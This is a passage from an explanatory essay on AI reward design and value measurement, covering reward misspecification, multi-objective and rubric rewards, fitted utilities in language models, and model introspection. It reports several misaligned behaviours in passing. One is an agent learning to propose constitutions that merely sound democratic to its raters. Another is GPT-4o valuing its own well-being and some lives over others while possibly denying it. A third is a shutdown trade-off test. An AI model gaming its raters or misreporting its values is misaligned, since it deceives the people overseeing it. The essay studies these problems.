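This is the same problem as with the robot and the marble floor. Having more concepts may even make it worse, because the agent then has more features that fit. In this case the developers can solve it easily by adding one quiet flat on the ground floor and rewarding the agent with 1 for choosing it. Only the first row then still fits.

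More examples don't always help an agent learn the intended feature. Suppose people read an agent's proposals for a new constitution and reward the ones they judge to be democratic. Some proposals sound democratic but would leave power with a few officials, and the readers don't notice. The reward then follows "sounds democratic to the readers" in every example, including the ones where this differs from "is democratic". An agent that learned "is democratic" would therefore fit the examples less well than one that learned "sounds democratic to the readers". Wentworth's quiet genocide example has the same problem, which can occur even if the agent understands democracy better than its readers do.

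Developers can also tell a language model to value democracy, and the word now refers to roughly the right concept. However, understanding an instruction doesn't by itself motivate an agent to carry it out. An agent could understand the instruction perfectly and follow it only as far as doing so earned approval.

Suppose, finally, that the readers make no mistakes and the agent always proposes democratic constitutions. Democracy might then have basic value for the agent, or the agent might propose democratic constitutions for the sake of the reward that follows, as in the case of grinding the coffee beans. To tell which, we would have to see what the agent does when it expects no reward for democracy, and training that always rewards democracy contains no such case.

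## How do artificial agents combine several values into one choice?

Developers usually want an agent to have several good qualities. A language model that answers medical questions should be accurate, clear and careful about risks. In reinforcement learning, the agent normally receives its reward as a single number, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy a gain in clarity is worth. Leaving a quality out can do the damage that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, but even a developer who lists every quality needs a rule for combining them.

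### Is a single number enough?

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of one numerical signal. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton suggested that intelligence and all its abilities can arise from maximizing reward. They acknowledged that an agent can have several objectives, but said that a single number can represent a weighted combination of them.

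In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. One of their arguments is that goals change. Suppose an agent finds flats for our tenant. Flat A scores 6 for quiet and 1 for light, and flat B scores 2 for quiet and 6 for light. If the agent has learned only the totals, 7 and 8, it will keep recommending B after the tenant stops caring about light. An agent that has learned the scores separately can switch to A at once.

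Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, so they conclude that no single signal could combine the two. This doesn't follow, because a signal could give hunger a low weight after a meal and a high weight two days later. An animal that is hungry and in pain also has to decide which need to deal with first. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with several rewards still maximizes some measure of utility, so much of the dispute is about whether to combine the values before the agent learns or when it chooses.

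Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when a single reward is enough. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. Their first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The preferences must be complete, contain no cycles, and stay the same when we mix each of two gambles with the same chance of a third (*independence*). They must also be *continuous*, meaning that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

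These conditions give every whole history a utility. They don't guarantee a reward for each step that depends only on that step, because what a step adds could depend on everything before it. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition. If we put the same step t in front of two histories, the difference in value between them must be multiplied by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. They prove that an agent's preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some reward r and factor γ give:

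u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

If γ is always 1, the value of a history is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Steps then play the same role in a history as features do in a flat. The fifth condition also resembles utility independence, since the first step can shift or shrink the scale for what follows but can't reverse it.

A cook who shouldn't serve the same dish two days running violates the fifth condition. After soup, fish is better than soup, but after fish, soup is better. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's current situation. We can easily fix the cook's case by including yesterday's dish in the description of today's situation, much as we can add an entry for a combination to Pollock's database.

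Risk can create the same need for memory. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in the total enough, it should choose whichever number brings the total to 1, so its best choice depends on what it has already received.

Other goals violate independence. Suppose a driverless taxi should be as fast as possible, provided that its *average* energy use stays within a budget.

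| Route | Speed | Energy left in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The taxi should prefer A to B, because B exceeds the budget. But an even chance of B or C just meets the budget and has an average speed of 2.5, compared with only 1 for an even chance of A or C. Mixing both routes with C reverses the preference, so no single reward can represent this goal. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. A taxi firm with a monthly energy budget could sensibly have this goal, so the reversal doesn't prove that the goal is irrational.

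Completeness is also a substantial assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject incomparable and incommensurable goals.

### What a weighted sum can't choose

Suppose three flats score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for quiet and light. If quiet has weight w and light has weight 1 − w, the flats' weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the weights must be at least 0.5, so one of the first two flats always scores at least 5, and no weights can make the balanced flat win. The balanced flat does win if flats are ranked by their lowest score, because its lowest score is 4 and the others' is 0.

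The balanced flat is a defensible choice, since neither of the other flats is better on both features. If it scored (6, 6), a weighted sum would select it for any weight on quiet between 0.4 and 0.6. Vamplew and colleagues mention the failure of weighted sums to select some balanced options as one reason to keep rewards separate.

The limit matters less when the agent can alternate between options. Someone who spent half of each week in each extreme flat would average 5 for both features, compared with 4 in the balanced flat. If only the averages matter, the weighted sum correctly rules out the balanced flat. But alternating doesn't help a tenant who can rent only one flat, or a patient who needs one answer that is both accurate and clear.

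The example is also compatible with comparing the flats by a single number. The lower of a flat's two scores is a single number, and so is the sum of their square roots, which is 3.16 for each extreme flat and 4 for the balanced one. So Silver and colleagues could keep a single reward and give up the weighted sum. But an agent that collects the two scores over many steps must track both totals to know which is lower.

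### Separate scores for separate qualities

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues (2024) built one that gives separate scores for 19 qualities, such as correctness, verbosity and safety, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. A small additional network learns to weight the scores for each request. Safety can therefore count for more in a question about poisons than in one about poems, much as the weight of a reason varies with context in Tucker's theory.

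Another approach changes the scores before adding them. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Zihao Wang and colleagues subtract a reference score from each score and then apply the "log-sigmoid" function:

Transformed score = −ln(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is how far the response scores above the reference. The function rises steeply when x is low and levels off when x is high, so improving a poor score raises the total more than improving a good one by the same amount. If the scores in the three-flats example were values of x, each extreme option would total about −0.69, and the balanced option would win with a total of about −0.04.

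Suppose the sigmoid of x, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is the probability that a response is good enough in one respect, and that the respects are independent. Adding the logarithms is then equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so each total is the logarithm of the chance that a response is good enough in both respects. That chance is 96 per cent for the balanced option and 50 per cent for each extreme option. The rule is still additive in Keeney's sense, because it adds a value for each quality. It can choose the balanced option because those values no longer rise in proportion to the original scores.

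*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) addresses how a reward score can stop tracking the quality of responses. Raising one component of the reward improves responses up to a point, then makes them worse. When components are correlated, that point also depends on the other components. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights during training to keep each component within its useful range. A developer who uses this method has to find out where each range ends as well as how much each quality matters.

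### Rewards from a checklist

A more recent method gives each question its own *rubric*, or list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions in medicine and science. Larger models wrote the rubrics, usually with a reference answer to guide them. Another model, the judge, then compared the small model's answers with the rubrics.

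In one version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

Reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall has a weight of 0.9. In the other version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives the answer one overall rating from 1 to 10.

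One of the questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending a safe dose of about 150 milliequivalents), three important ones, an optional one and a pitfall. The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except recommending the dose would score 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. An answer that meets both essential criteria, avoids the pitfall and meets one important criterion would score 3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68. So the weighted sum can give a higher score to an answer that leaves out the dose the doctor asked for.

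Gunjal and colleagues found that the version with an overall rating gave the best results. Compared with training in which the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without any criteria, it improved scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may favour a model trained on them, but GPQA-Diamond does not use them. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well than using a rubric for each question.

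In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations. With the rubrics, the judge again gave one overall rating.

| What the judge used to rate answers in training | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
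| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. When Gunjal and colleagues removed labels such as "essential" and "important" from the criteria, the score rose from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. When they kept only the essential criteria, the score fell to 34.9 per cent. Dawes similarly found that formulas with equal weights predict well if they include the right features. However, Gunjal's judge may have given some criteria more weight than others even without the labels.

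The success of overall ratings also doesn't show that the judge combines criteria by some better rule, since the judge may just add them up roughly.

Developers can also combine rubrics with rewards based on something a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that researchers who combined the two got better results than with either alone.

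The weights in such a mixture can give one quality partial priority. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes agents that search for information. Their reward is the score for the final answer plus a quarter of the score for progress in the search, where both scores range from 0 to 1. A completely correct answer always beats a completely wrong one, because it earns at least 1 and the wrong one earns at most 0.25. But an answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search beats one that scores 0.8 after a useless search, by 0.85 to 0.8.

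### Do language models have a consistent ranking of outcomes?

A developer who knows the reward still doesn't know what the trained model values, because several sets of values can fit the same training. Researchers have therefore tried to infer models' values from the choices the models make.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. They assumed that this utility varies randomly around a mean μ with a variance σ²:

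Probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. For example, if the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit was better for larger models, and the largest had cyclic preferences over fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

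To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of each quantity N of a good:

Utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

Researchers could then calculate how much of one good a model valued as much as a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, it may deny valuing people from one country more than people from another.

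A model could produce the same 500 utilities by adding feature values or by evaluating each outcome as a whole, so these results don't show what the models' values attach to.

### Are the measured values real?

One criticism concerns the forced choice between A and B. Some models choose "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average the results from the two orders, which makes the utilities fit better. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) instead let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. The models gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time.

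"Depends" may be the right answer when a model is asked which of two values matters more. "Privacy matters more than truthfulness" is as indefinite as "quiet matters more than light" until we know how much of each is at stake. When Mahajan and colleagues counted only the comparisons in which a model took a side, its ranking of values usually matched its forced choices in specific dilemmas more closely. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the ranking and the choices rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation often fell to zero or below, because few decisive answers remained.

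Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs in a simple game. A model could choose 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points, but choosing 3 also had a consequence, such as shutdown or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. They found no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, and a meaningfully coherent one in only five. They conclude that the models lack unified preferences. However, a model with coherent preferences would also show no trade-off if it cared about points and not about shutdown.

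Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the fitted utilities also motivate behaviour. They first repeated the measurement with seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices that hadn't been used to fit them. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition. They told each model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in the model's ranking. Other models, which weren't told which outcome was at stake, judged the texts.

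| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better when told to try, and they wrote worse for a harmful cause, but they didn't write better for outcomes they ranked high. This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as general motives. It doesn't conflict with the museum example, because there the model only had to choose an outcome.

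*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions substantially better than the preferences the models state.

### Can a model report the weights it uses?

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave language models values for single features and tested whether the models could describe them. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For example, Macbeth chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always chose the flat with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

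The researchers then estimated the weights behind the models' choices between new options. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. When the models reported how much each attribute counted, their reports correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense because, for example, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Without this training, the same models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights.

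Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to about 0.75. Reports also improved for new characters, whose preferences the models had to generate themselves.

The models may not have been observing their own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) emphasizes, that training on Macbeth's choices could also have taught the models the fact that Macbeth likes low ceilings. A model could then report this fact without using it to choose.

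Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a connection between models' choices and their reports of the weights behind them. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest came to report the new weights accurately, and it did so late in training. In a closer study of that model, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights early in training, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

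Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of the trained network affected choices and which affected reports. In models that reported accurately, the same layer mattered most for both, while in the other models, choices depended most on a later layer. This suggests that an accurate report and the choice it describes can have a common source. It is also some evidence that the model stores information about feature values in a form it can use for more than one purpose. But these models were trained on weighted sums, so the results don't show that models combine features this way without such training.

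Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied language models without special training. The models chose between drugs, policies or software products that were low, medium or high on each of four attributes. A weighted sum of the differences between the options predicted 80 per cent of new choices. The attribute that a model called most important contributed most to the sum only 61 per cent of the time. A few feature weights can therefore summarize much of what the models choose, although, as with Dawes's judges, this doesn't prove that the models themselves add up weighted values.

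Models are also poor at reporting other influences on their answers. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), eleven leading models had to report whether a user's suggestion had affected an answer. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.66. Training raised one small model's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. So developers can't yet discover a model's values just by asking it, but training may make its reports more reliable.

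### Should an agent represent human values as preferences?

Most of these methods start from somebody's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are a poor basic representation of human values. One of their reasons, which is close to Thoma's, is that a preference leaves out what the person values about the thing they prefer. They also argue that a utility function doesn't allow for the possibility that some values have no common measure, that rational agents need not maximize expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards.

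A defender of preferences can reply that standards have to be combined too. An assistant that should be both honest and kind must sometimes choose between a blunter answer and a gentler one, and its choices show a preference. Preferences can also be incomplete, since a CP-net can leave many pairs of options unranked.

This reply shows that preferences can describe what an agent does with its standards and don't require a common measure for every value, but it doesn't show that preferences are basic. An assistant that knows only that a patient preferred one answer to another can't tell whether the patient preferred it for its accuracy or its tone, and it needs to know this to answer the next question well.
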